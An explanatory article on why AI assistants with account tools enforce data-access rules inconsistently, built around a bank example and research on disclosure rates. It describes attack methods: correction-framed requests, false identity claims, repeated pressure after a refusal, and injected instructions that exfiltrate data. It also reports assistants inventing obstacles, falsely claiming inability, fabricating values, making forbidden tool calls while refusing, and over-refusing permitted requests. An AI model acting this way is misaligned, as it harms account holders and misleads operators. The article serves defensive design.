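# Enforcing data-access rules in AI assistants with account tools: why a model can refuse a balance query and then answer it when reworded

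## What happens when an assistant refuses a balance query and then answers it?

An AI assistant with account tools is a language model plus the software that lets it converse and look up a company's records. Banks use these assistants to identify callers and answer questions about balances, and IT help desks and delivery firms use similar ones. The organisation that deploys the assistant, called its operator, sets access rules that state who may see which data and under what conditions. For example, a bank's rule might allow the assistant to discuss an account only with the account holder.

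Assistants apply data-access rules inconsistently, and one may refuse to give a balance but then give it when the customer rewords the question, repeats it or asks indirectly. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, compared disclosure rates for different requests, using invented personal records and a rule that forbade the model to pass one person's data to another. When a logged-in user asked outright for someone else's details, the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, an open Swiss model, disclosed protected data in 4% of cases. When the user supplied a wrong value and asked for a correction, the rate was 95%. Only the request differed between these two conditions, since the rule and the user's rights were the same.

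### The path of one query

Dana logs in to a bank's assistant. Dana's housemate, Lee, has $13,000 in an account at the same bank. Dana asks the assistant for Lee's balance, which Dana has no right to see.

Logging in authenticates the user, which means it establishes who they are. The bank's software checks a password or a code and stores the result as the session identity, which stays fixed whatever anyone types in the chat. Authorisation is a separate step that decides what an identified user may see or do. A valid login establishes that the user is Dana, but not whether Dana may see Lee's balance, so an assistant can identify the user correctly and still make the wrong decision about access.

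The software then assembles the context, which is all the text the model can read when it writes a reply. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, comes first. *Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026), a study of attacks on voice assistants, includes the full system prompt of a mock bank agent. It sets the agent's role and tone, lists the functions the agent can use (balances, transactions, transfers, freezing an account) and requires the agent to verify the customer before using them. Dana's message follows the system prompt.

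The model then produces either text for Dana or a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out. In the mock bank, one function takes a phone number and the answer to a security question, and returns a token showing that the check succeeded. The balance function takes that token and an account type, such as checking or savings. The model writes the call, but the bank's software runs it and adds the balance to the context. The model then reads the balance and writes its reply to Dana.

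The result depends largely on whether the token or the model identifies the account in that call. The mock bank's balance function has no field for a customer's name, so the token determines whose balance comes back. Other tools take a customer or account identifier as an argument, and the model fills it in. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), a paper on keeping customers' data apart in shared services, treats this as a basic weakness because the argument comes from a probabilistic process that depends on everything in the context, so the prompt, not the user's credential, sets the limits of the request. With such a tool, Dana's session can produce a well-formed call for Lee's balance. Whether the call succeeds depends on what the software behind the tool checks.

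The assistant also has to work out which customer is meant, because "Lee" is not an account number and the bank may have several customers called Lee. Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond Document Retrieval*, describes the steps needed to answer a question from a database. The system has to match the name to one customer record, check that the user may access that customer and that kind of data, choose a source, write the query, run it and put the result into words. If the name fits several records, Ahmed's design asks the user to choose, but only from records the user may see, because a full list would disclose who banks there.

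### Where the access rule can act

Software outside the model can enforce the rule before the balance enters the context. It compares the request with the session identity and the access rules, and returns an error instead of the balance if the rules don't allow the request. The model then has no balance to disclose, however Dana phrases the question. Software that does this for every data request is called an authorisation layer. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) built a simple version into a simulated electricity company's billing line. No account tool works until the caller's account number, name and one further detail match the records. After that, the tools use the verified account and don't accept an account identifier from the model.

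Otherwise the rule takes effect only when the model writes its reply. The $13,000 is already in the context, and only the model's compliance with an instruction keeps it from Dana. Otroshi Shahreza's experiments use the simplest version of this arrangement, with the records in the system prompt and no filter or access control anywhere else. In this setup, a refusal does not guarantee that the model will withhold the data. In one reply, the smaller Apertus model said it could not confirm or correct the information, then gave the protected number in the next sentence.

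A model can also decline to make the tool call, which keeps the figure out of the context for that turn. This is the model's choice rather than an enforced check, and the model chooses again based on the text of each message. Declining once therefore doesn't prevent it from making the call in response to Dana's next message.

### What may lie behind the refusal

Suppose Dana asks for Lee's balance and the assistant says it cannot share it. Dana rewords the question, and the assistant answers "$13,000". The transcript does not show what the assistant did between the two replies, and several sequences of events could produce the same transcript.

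In the simplest case, the model did not fetch the balance the first time. It refused Dana's first message without making a tool call. Her second message triggered the call, and only then did the balance enter the context. The wording of a reply is poor evidence of whether a look-up took place, because models can describe look-ups that never happened. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests chat assistants on simulated users, records a customer-service agent that announced a look-up or validation in seven consecutive replies without running a tool. The underlying model, Muse Glimmer 30B, made no tool call in 660 of its 1,452 customer-service conversations. *PersonaChatBench* notes that a fault in the surrounding software may have discarded calls the model did make, but even then the look-up described to the customer had not taken place.

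Alternatively, the assistant may have fetched the balance the first time and withheld it. The model calls tools before it writes its final answer, so it can refuse a request after the call has already run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six frontier models of the time with mock tools in finance, health and four other regulated fields. They counted the cases in which a model made a forbidden call but refused in its final text. All six models did this. It still happened 219 times when the system prompt told the model to verify that an action was authorised before calling any tool. Five of the seven scenarios in each field used adversarial framing, so the count does not show how often this happens with ordinary customers.

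Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found the same split in seven smaller open-weight models, where a written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the tool calls that the models made on harmful requests. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared separate runs, giving a model matched versions of a request with and without tools. Among the harmful requests that a model refused in plain chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available. Both studies concern requests that are harmful or improper on their face. Dana's request is an everyday question from the wrong person, so a model has less reason to avoid the call.

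Of the two cases, the bank is worse off when the model fetches the balance and then withholds it. Lee's balance is then in the context, and a later reply can disclose it without another tool call for the software to check. The balance may also have leaked already, because some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and interfaces may display that text or logs may keep it. Otroshi Shahreza tested four model families that have such a mode and found that 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, contained protected data in the reasoning but not in the final answer.

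The refusal may also be untrue. The assistant tells Dana that it has no access to account balances, although the balance tool is there and working. The system prompt that Li and colleagues wrote for their mock bank instructs the agent not to say that it cannot access account information. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) examines demonstrably false claims of inability, and studies the mere presence of a tool in the context as a trigger for them. Because the assistant never applied a rule, its call when Dana asks again only looks like a change of mind about one.

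Sometimes the false reason is elaborate. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) tested a banking agent built on GPT-4o, now an old model, that had to help with billing but could not open the billing records. They then ruled out its honest explanations one by one. In six of eight long sessions under the stronger settings, the agent invented obstacles, including a delayed hand-off between two computer systems that appeared nowhere in its instructions. When honest explanations were still available, it invented none in 360 turns. The experiment shows that a bank assistant can invent a technical fault instead of stating its real constraint, but not how often one would do so without that pressure.

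The figure in the second answer warrants the same suspicion. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents whose tool had failed either asserted a value they did not have or made up a reason for withholding one in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. This happened mainly when the tool's response did not indicate the failure. An assistant that gives a balance for Lee may therefore have disclosed the real one or made one up. Meyer and colleagues note that their locked tools can stop a model from retrieving facts but not from inventing them. The operator can determine which happened by checking the record of tool calls and results, which Dana never sees.

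### Which answer was the mistake

When an assistant refuses a balance query and then answers it, either response could be the error. In Dana's case, the error was a false permit, because the assistant disclosed Lee's balance to someone the rule excludes. If Dana had asked about Dana's own account after a valid login, the words on the screen could have been identical, but the error would have been the refusal. That is a false denial, in which the assistant withholds data from someone the rule allows to see it.

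| Situation | Right response | The mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Dana, logged in, asks for Dana's own balance | Give it | Refusing is a false denial |
| Dana, logged in, asks for Lee's balance | Refuse | Disclosing is a false permit |
| Dana, logged in, claims in the chat to be Lee | Refuse, since the session identity is still Dana | Disclosing is a false permit |
| An unverified caller asks for Lee's balance | Verify the caller first | Disclosing before the check is a false permit, even if the caller proves to be Lee; refusing after a successful check is a false denial |
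| Lee has registered Dana as a representative, and the rule mentions only "the account holder" | Unsettled until the operator clarifies the rule | Neither answer can count as an error yet |

The last row shows a fault in the rule itself, which a more careful model or software cannot fix. The rule can also permit only half of an answer, as when Dana asks for both housemates' balances at once. Ahmed writes that a designer can then reject the whole request, return the permitted part with an explanation, or ask the user to narrow the question. An operator that has not chosen one of these should expect the assistant to do all three at different times.

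*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests models on office tasks where either acting or refusing can be a mistake. It pairs each suspicious task with a legitimate one that has the same business goal but different permission facts. In one family of tasks, the right response depends on whether a caller is the account holder or a registered proxy. The 12 models tested handled both tasks correctly in 79.1% of 6,594 paired runs. In 747 pairs they completed the permitted task but also carried out the prohibited action in the other task, and in 579 they avoided the prohibited action but failed the permitted task.

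Models differ in which error they make more often. GPT 6 Astra took prohibited actions in 0.9% of suspicious runs and left 15.8% of permitted tasks incomplete, while Seed 2.1 Turbo took prohibited actions in 37.3% of suspicious runs and left 9.4% of permitted tasks incomplete. Not every incomplete task was a refusal, so the 15.8% figure may overstate how often GPT 6 Astra wrongly denied a request. Still, a bank that looked only at disclosures would not see that GPT 6 Astra left more permitted tasks incomplete than Seed 2.1 Turbo did.

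An unverified caller is also difficult to handle because the assistant has no evidence either way. When Zhao and Lin removed the record that would have settled a permission, models carried out the restricted action in 10.3% of runs, compared with 3.5% when the record showed that permission was absent. Four privacy tasks, about running totals and individual consent, account for 61 of the 100 actions taken without evidence, and the gap nearly disappears in the other tasks. This is weak evidence that models generally treat missing proof as permission, but it is enough to justify testing whether they do.

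A correct refusal also doesn't mean that anything checked the rule. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails, which are checks that run before an agent acts, on the same operation with and without valid permission. Many of the blocks came from reviews that failed to produce a usable decision. A guardrail that fails this way would withhold Lee's balance from both Dana and Lee.

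### How this differs from prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads. *The Stochastic Deputy* gives the usual openings: an assistant that summarises incoming email, reads a support ticket or takes in a supplier's PDF is one whose tool calls an outsider can shape. At Dana's bank, a stranger might send Lee a small payment with instructions in the reference line. When Lee asks for recent transactions, the assistant reads the stranger's text along with the rest. (Some writers also use the term for a user's own attempts to override the system prompt.)

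When Dana asks about Lee, by contrast, the request comes openly from the user and may contain no instruction beyond the question. The simulated users in Otroshi Shahreza's tests sent messages of one or two sentences, with no injected text and no elaborate scheme to disable the model's safeguards, so a filter that searches documents for planted commands would have found nothing in them.

Planted text may lead the model to request another customer's account. Software that compares the tool call with the session identity blocks that request for the same reason it blocks Dana's. This check offers less protection when the planted text misuses Lee's own session, because Lee is entitled to the data.

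## Why does rewording the question change the answer?

If no software compares Dana's request with the session identity, the bank's access rule is just a sentence or two in the system prompt, which the model processes in the same way as the rest of the context. The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of one) at a time, using all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A rule against discussing other people's accounts makes the opening words of a refusal more probable and "$13,000" less probable, but no step looks up whether Dana may see Lee's balance. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with traditional systems, whose permissions are explicit and deterministic, and notes that a language model has no built-in notion of who is asking.

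A rule that works by shifting probabilities can shift them by different amounts in different models, or in the wrong direction. *SOCpilot* (2026), a study of models that help respond to security incidents, gave two of them the same written policy. With the policy in the prompt, GPT-5.2 broke the policy's approval rules slightly less often, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke them much more often.

The model must also recognise when a message falls under the rule. A direct question about Lee's balance closely matches a rule against disclosing balances. If Dana instead states a wrong figure and asks the assistant to fix it, an accurate correction would disclose the same $13,000, but the request resembles checking a form, where the main aim is normally accuracy. Requests to translate or summarise a record also resemble routine work.

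### One rule, seven requests

The contrast between direct requests and corrections comes from a larger experiment by Otroshi Shahreza. Each system prompt described a service (a hospital portal, a company's HR assistant, a tax office, a health insurer or a municipal social service), stated the confidentiality rule and listed one record each for the logged-in user, the person the user asked about and a bystander. The rule named the logged-in user and prohibited revealing anyone else's data, even in part, in translation or in summary.

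With the rule in three languages and the requests in six, this made 90 scenarios. Each scenario had seven requests. One was a direct request for the other person's social security number and diagnosis. Three were requests to correct a wrong value, and three were requests to translate that person's record, summarise all the records or export them. The wrong numbers were random, so the model could correct them only by copying the true number from the record. A program then searched each reply for protected identifiers.

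All models ran at temperature 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the software always picks the most probable one. The table gives the percentage of requests that led a model to disclose protected data.

| Model | Direct request | Correction | Correction, stricter rule | Translate, summarise or export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 26 | 96 | 93 | 61 |
| Apertus 70B | 4 | 95 | 88 | 91 |
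| Qwen3 8B | 4 | 87 | 78 | 47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0 | 66 | 21 | 10 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 23 | 70 | 69 | 85 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 8 | 62 | 50 | 94 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 60 | 76 | 70 | 78 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 27 | 13 | 27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An operator that tested Apertus 70B only with direct questions would miss most of its leaks. It was better than the smaller Apertus model at refusing direct requests, about as bad at refusing corrections, and worse at refusing translations, summaries and exports. The rule named translation and summary, so missing wording can't explain those leaks.

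Not every model has this weakness. Gemma 4 31B disclosed no identifier in response to any of these requests, though it did answer yes-or-no questions about the records. A model that leaks nothing in ninety direct requests could still have a true leak rate of up to about 4%. All twelve models are open-weight and have at most 70 billion parameters. The results apply to these scenarios and don't measure how often customers obtain such data in practice.

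Correction requests may work because models don't treat correcting a value as disclosing it. Of the 516 replies in which the two Apertus models leaked data after such a request, 90% told the user that the value was wrong and supplied the right one. Otroshi Shahreza also tested models with written reasoning switched on. Among the models that leaked data, the reasoning mentioned the rule in 59% to 84% of leaks, depending on the model, but stated that a correction would itself disclose the data in at most 2%. Olmo 3.1 32B Think, whose final answers almost never leaked data, included this point in its reasoning in 86% of the cases where it withheld the value. Written reasoning may not show what actually drives an answer, but this difference is what we would expect if the explanation is right.

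An operator might add the missing case to the rule. The stricter rule in the table barred the model from confirming, correcting or completing another person's details, even if the user had already given a wrong value. Under this rule, Qwen3 32B's leak rate fell from 66% to 21%, but Apertus 8B's fell only from 96% to 93%. In 30% of these Apertus leaks, the reply also contained a refusal, so the model had connected the request with the rule and still disclosed the value.

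The wording of the rule can also affect the answer. When Otroshi Shahreza rearranged one sentence of the Italian rule without changing its meaning, Olmo 3 7B's leaks on direct requests fell from 67% to 33%. Apertus 8B leaked heavily under every version of the Italian rule, with no significant change.

### What changed during training

Apertus's developers publish a version of the model from after each stage of post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example conversations. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that a checker can verify, as in mathematics and code. Preference optimisation trains it to favour the better of two replies. The 8B model has one more stage, which aligns it with a written charter.

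| Stage completed | 8B, direct | 8B, correction | 70B, direct | 70B, correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30 | 71 | 24 | 84 |
| Reinforcement learning | 29 | 82 | 32 | 96 |
| Preference optimisation | 26 | 97 | 4 | 95 |
| Charter alignment | 26 | 96 | – | – |

Disclosure after correction requests rose at both sizes during reinforcement learning. That stage rewarded correct answers and contained no safety prompts, which is consistent with the rise. Otroshi Shahreza cautions, however, that the study's design cannot establish the cause. The charter stage barely changed either rate, even though the charter calls for protecting personal information and the model's score for following it rose from 57 to 67.

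In the 70B model, preference optimisation cut leaks on direct requests from 32% to 4% but barely changed leaks on corrections. The model also became much more likely to refuse in general. In the developers' own tests, its refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose from 2.9% after fine-tuning to 67.6% after alignment, with most of the increase during preference optimisation. Training had made the model refuse requests that look forbidden, but not requests that lead to the same disclosure in another way.

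### Wording or chance?

A correction request changes the task as well as the wording. Two of the correction requests come closer to differing only in wording, since both concern the same social security number. In one, the user asked the model to confirm the number and correct it if necessary. In the other, the user said a form had rejected the number and asked where the mistake was. Qwen3 32B disclosed the true number in 44% of the first kind and 73% of the second. The wording made little difference for Apertus 8B, which disclosed the number almost every time (97% and 93%).

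Studies of other kinds of refusal also find that sensitivity to wording depends on the model. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) placed a statement that the user was a lawyer before 200 sensitive requests, then replaced it with a paraphrase of similar length and style. Apertus refused 34 requests with the original statement and 57 with the paraphrase, while Llama's refusals rose only from 11 to 12. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), changing a single word altered refusal rates in small open models but only slightly affected how harmful the replies were.

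A model's overall refusal rate does not show how consistent it is. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, took 2,000 harmless prompts that resemble risky ones and wrote five paraphrases of each. At temperature 0, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the set. The researchers compared every refused prompt with the most similar prompts the model had accepted, and scored how differently the model processed them. About 41% of Mistral's refusals passed the threshold for a severe inconsistency, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The paraphrases only had to reach a moderate similarity score, so some pairs may differ in meaning as well as wording.

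Random sampling can also change the answer, even when the question stays the same. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures, and classified every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. At temperature 1, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one classification across the five runs. At temperature 0, between 4.9% and 12% still did. Larsen attributes the variation at temperature 0 to small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations and to errors by the model that classified the replies.

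Noise of that size cannot turn 4% into 95%. Otroshi Shahreza's comparison also ran at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness, so the difference between direct requests and corrections comes from the request. In a deployed assistant with a higher temperature, both wording and random sampling affect the answer. If Dana rewords the question once and gets the balance, she can't tell which of the two caused the change. The operator would have to send each wording many times to find out.

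### Do findings about harmful requests apply to access rules?

Most research on refusals concerns requests for dangerous or offensive material. Some of it examines the model's internal state, which at each token is a long list of numbers. Researchers average these lists over prompts that call for a refusal and over harmless prompts, then subtract one average from the other to get a "refusal direction". Earlier work suggested that a single direction governs refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports directions for 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. Most pairs of directions had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

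Adding any of these directions to the model's internal state made it refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Removing the safety direction largely eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts in the non-safety sets. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found separate directions for refusals based on missing knowledge and on safety, and adding either one generally raised refusal rates. These experiments suggest that models have a general tendency to refuse, plus features specific to each reason for refusing. Joad and colleagues did not test requests that are allowed for one user but not another, so it is still unclear whether access rules have their own direction.

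The general readiness probably does carry over to access rules, and it is the part that a system prompt changes most easily. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with system prompts that set different priorities, such as answering directly or refusing unsafe requests. They separated two quantities with signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses, and *z* the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

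*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart, and

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

measures its reluctance to refuse anything at all.

Prompts that emphasised refusing gave an average *c* of 0.302, and prompts that emphasised answering gave 0.553. All 13 models shifted in the same direction. The effect on *d′* was much smaller and varied between models. With *d′* held at 2.3, close to the averages in the study, lowering *c* from 0.553 to 0.302 raises correct refusals from about 72% to 80% and wrongful refusals from about 4% to 7%. If access rules behave similarly, a system prompt that emphasises refusing would protect Lee's balance somewhat better but also deny more customers access to their own balances.

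Recognising the forbidden request is less likely to carry over, because the wording of a harmful request usually shows that it is harmful. In an exploratory analysis, Larsen found that decisions were more consistent for prompts with obviously alarming words. None of the 15 self-harm prompts was unstable, compared with 89% of the 112 copyright prompts, where the boundary is less clear. Dana's question contains no such word, so the model has to compare the name in it with the name of the logged-in user.

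Sometimes the context does not contain the facts needed to decide whether a request is allowed. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) added an organisation's general rules to the system prompt but withheld the details about particular people and files that the agents needed to apply them. Violations fell from 286 to 122 of 300 risky cases. The rules made the agents more careful, but the agents still lacked those details.

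### Training models to put the operator first

Developers also train models to give the operator's instructions priority over the user's. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models were vulnerable because they often treated text from the operator and untrusted users as equally important. They proposed an explicit ranking and a way to generate data for training models to follow it.

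*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states the ranking as a procedure. The procedure starts with all possible replies and goes through the instructions from highest to lowest priority. At each instruction, it keeps only the remaining replies that satisfy the instruction, or ignores the instruction if none do. At Dana's bank, the system prompt removes every reply that reveals Lee's balance. None of the remaining replies satisfy Dana's request for the balance, so the model should ignore the request.

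To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5 Mini simple tasks with a strict instruction from the operator, such as keeping a PIN secret. An attacking model wrote user messages to make GPT-5 Mini break the instruction, and a program graded the result. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The training set also contained harmless requests disguised as forbidden ones. Without them, the model became slightly more robust, but its score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831 and its helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613. A model can therefore appear to obey the operator better partly because it refuses more requests of every kind.

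Newer models do very well on tests of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.99% robustness against users who try to override higher-priority instructions. But a user who asks for a wrong number to be fixed is not openly trying to override anything, and the procedure rules out the disclosing reply only if the model infers that a correction would reveal the balance. The PIN tasks also differ from an access rule because the secret must be kept from every user, whereas Lee's balance may be shown to Lee but not to Dana. High scores on explicit conflicts are good evidence that a model will follow the operator's instructions once it has identified a conflict, but weaker evidence that it will identify one.

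Some training addresses that earlier step. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to work out how the operator's and the user's instructions relate before they answer. Its training data includes both requests that conflict with the system prompt and requests that don't. *HIPO* (2026) instead treats compliance with the system prompt as a constraint the model must satisfy while it learns to be useful. After this training, the share of the model's attention (the weight it gives to earlier text) on the system prompt rose from 82.2% to 82.7%. A shift this small is weak evidence of how the model would classify an unfamiliar request.

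### How repeated tries add up

A low disclosure rate can still give a persistent user a good chance of success. Suppose that each try has a probability *p* of obtaining the balance and that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others. The chance that every one of *n* tries fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

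If *p* is 2%, the chance that all 50 tries fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so Dana has a 64% chance of getting the balance at least once. OpenAI gives a failure rate of 0.01% for GPT-6 Astra on explicit overrides. At that rate, her chance would be about 0.5% with 50 tries and about 9.5% with 1,000.

Real tries are not independent, and figures from Guo and colleagues show the effect. They asked 127 people to attack GPT-5 Mini, the trained version, and the trained version with a second check on its output. Participants refined their attacks as they went and earned bonuses for success. The fourth column below applies the formula to the average number of tries and the success rate per try.

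| Model tested | Average tries per task | Success per try | Formula's prediction | Tasks actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 32.8 | 1.5% | 39% | 36.2% |
| Trained version | 52.4 | 0.4% | 19% | 11.7% |
| Trained version with output check | 43.1 | 0.2% | 8% | 7.1% |

The formula overestimates in all three rows, most clearly for the trained version. The published rates per try are rounded, so the small difference in the last row may mean nothing. Successes probably cluster, with some tasks succeeding repeatedly and others never. In an extreme case, 2% of wordings always work and the rest never do. Repeating one randomly chosen wording 50 times would then give Dana only a 2% chance of success, while trying 50 different wordings chosen at random would give the full 64%. In general, if each task has its own fixed chance of success, the average result over all tasks cannot exceed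 the formula's prediction, because 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* rises more and more slowly as *p* grows.

Learning has the opposite effect, because a user who notices which requests nearly work can choose better ones, so *p* rises from one try to the next. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against a fixed version of their improved model, the attacker's success rate started low and gradually rose. An operator that measures *p* with a fixed list of questions could therefore underestimate what a determined user would achieve.

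Another reason tries within one conversation depend on each other is that the assistant's first refusal stays in the context. When Dana asks again, the model receives a different text, even if Dana repeats the first question word for word.

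## What carries over from one turn to the next?

A language model keeps nothing between replies. Each time Dana sends a message, the bank's software reassembles the context, usually with the earlier messages, replies and tool results, and the model reads it all. Anything in the context can affect the next answer. Besides the earlier refusal, the context may include Lee's balance, the model's written reasoning, Dana's claims about having passed a check, or a summary of older messages. Some assistants also add notes saved from previous sessions.

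### A balance that is already in the context

If the assistant fetched Lee's balance before refusing Dana's first request, the $13,000 is still in the context when she asks again. The model must keep the figure out of every later reply too.

Let *r*ₜ be the chance that the reply at turn *t* discloses the balance, given that no earlier reply did. The chance that the balance stays hidden through *n* turns is

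(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) … (1 − *r*ₙ).

This product doesn't require the turns to be independent, because each *r*ₜ already takes the earlier turns into account. If every *r*ₜ is 1%, the balance has about a 74% chance of staying hidden through 30 turns, so Dana has about a 26% chance of getting it.

Restricted data can also enter the context during a permitted task. If Dana pays Lee rent and the transfer tool returns Lee's whole record instead of a confirmation, Lee's balance enters the context too. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) studied how such data can leak. Their fictitious banking agent saw personal details while carrying out ordinary tasks for a customer. The material it read contained planted instructions to email those details to an outsider. The attack succeeded about 20% of the time on 16 tasks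 and about 15% on a larger set of 48.

The models refused requests for some kinds of data more often than others. When the planted text contained a request for both a balance and a password, a typical reply gave the balance and refused the password. Requests that left out the password succeeded 93% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while requests for the password alone failed against every model except Llama 4. These are older models, and the attacker was a third party, so the rates don't predict how often Dana would succeed. The pattern still doesn't suit an access rule, which depends on whose data it is rather than how secret that type of data sounds.

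An operator can limit this risk by having tools return only the fields a task needs. It can also remove a restricted result from the context once the model has refused, though this works only if no copy remains elsewhere.

### Reasoning that keeps a copy

The model's written reasoning is one likely place for a copy of protected data. Otroshi Shahreza sometimes found data there that the answer withheld. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly reduce these leaks for any model. Leaks also occurred when the request was unrelated to the data. When users asked about the deadline for a form, Olmo 3 7B Think reproduced other people's records in 32% of replies, counting both reasoning and answers.

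Otroshi Shahreza tested whether such a copy can reach the user in the second turn. He took conversations in which the model had withheld the data from its first answer but written it in its reasoning. He removed the other person's record from the system prompt, so the only copy was in the earlier reasoning. In the next message, the user said that the assistant had already looked up the data, and asked what it had found.

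| Model | Data only in reasoning, share of complete replies | Second answer repeated it | Second reasoning repeated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 13% | 8 of 57 | 12 of 57 |
| Apertus 8B | 7% | 2 of 22 | 8 of 22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22% | 2 of 107 | 29 of 107 |
| Qwen3 32B | 27% | 0 of 123 | 12 of 123 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 49% | 0 of 138 | 16 of 138 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 16% | 0 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
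| Gemma 4 31B | 3% | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

In one of the eight Olmo 3 7B Think failures, the model said it had no access to the person's data and then gave their social security number. The numbers are small, especially for Apertus 8B, and a model with no failures in 123 conversations could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. But the test shows that a refusal in the first turn can supply the information the model discloses in the second, even after the operator has removed the original record.

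Qwen3 32B never repeated the data in its second answer, but it copied the data into new reasoning in 12 conversations (last column). If the software also keeps that reasoning, the data stays in the context for later turns even after the first copy is deleted. An operator can avoid this by discarding reasoning after each turn, although any tool result in the context would remain.

### A claim that the check has already happened

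Dana might write that the assistant verified her earlier, or that Lee has made her a representative. That claim then stays in the context alongside the evidence of any real check. A real check can also mislead the model, because a message such as "verification successful" may apply to Dana's account but not Lee's.

Otroshi Shahreza tested a similar claim made within a single message. The access rule made an exception for registered representatives, who could receive another person's data. The user was logged in under one name but claimed to be the representative named in the record and to be using a partner's login. The system prompt stated who was logged in, so the model had the information it needed to reject the claim.

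With written reasoning on, Qwen3 8B disclosed the data in 91% of these cases, and in one published example its reasoning rationalized the mismatch between the claimed identity and the logged-in one. Reasoning raised Apertus 8B's disclosure rate from 31% to 57%, but lowered Gemma 4 12B's from 84% to 3%, and Gemma still served every genuine representative. Gemma's reasoning compared the two identities. Reasoning therefore helps when the model uses it to check the claim, but can do harm if the model looks for a way to explain the claim instead.

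### Pressure after a refusal

Users often object when a model refuses a request. In *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of a single objection on ten models of the time. Each model answered questions about news, finance, law or medicine using documents placed in its prompt. The user's first message combined an ordinary question with a request to reveal the prompt's contents. The second repeated the request and claimed that the model had forgotten an earlier instruction. The leak rate rose from 17.7% after the first message to 86.2% after the second. In finance it rose from 19.7% to 87.7%, and GPT-4's rate across all four subjects rose from 1.6% to 99.9%.

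In a smaller comparison, repeating the request with the claim about forgetting produced leaks in 86.5% of second turns, against 47.2% without the claim. When the same claim and request followed an innocent first message, the rate was 57.5%. So both the claim and the earlier attempt made leaks more likely. The models are now old, and they were protecting documents and instructions from every user, which is simpler than enforcing an access rule. With all the study's prompt-level defences combined, the average leak rate for the seven closed models was 5.3%.

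*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper, tests models under pressure for longer. A second language model plays a user who opens with a question that assumes a false fact or a stereotype, then argues for up to 25 turns, writing each challenge in response to the last answer. Tang and colleagues counted a collapse when the tested model asserted the false belief as a general truth, and they ended the conversation there. The table gives the percentage of 100 conversations that had collapsed by each point.

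| Model | False facts, 5 turns | False facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

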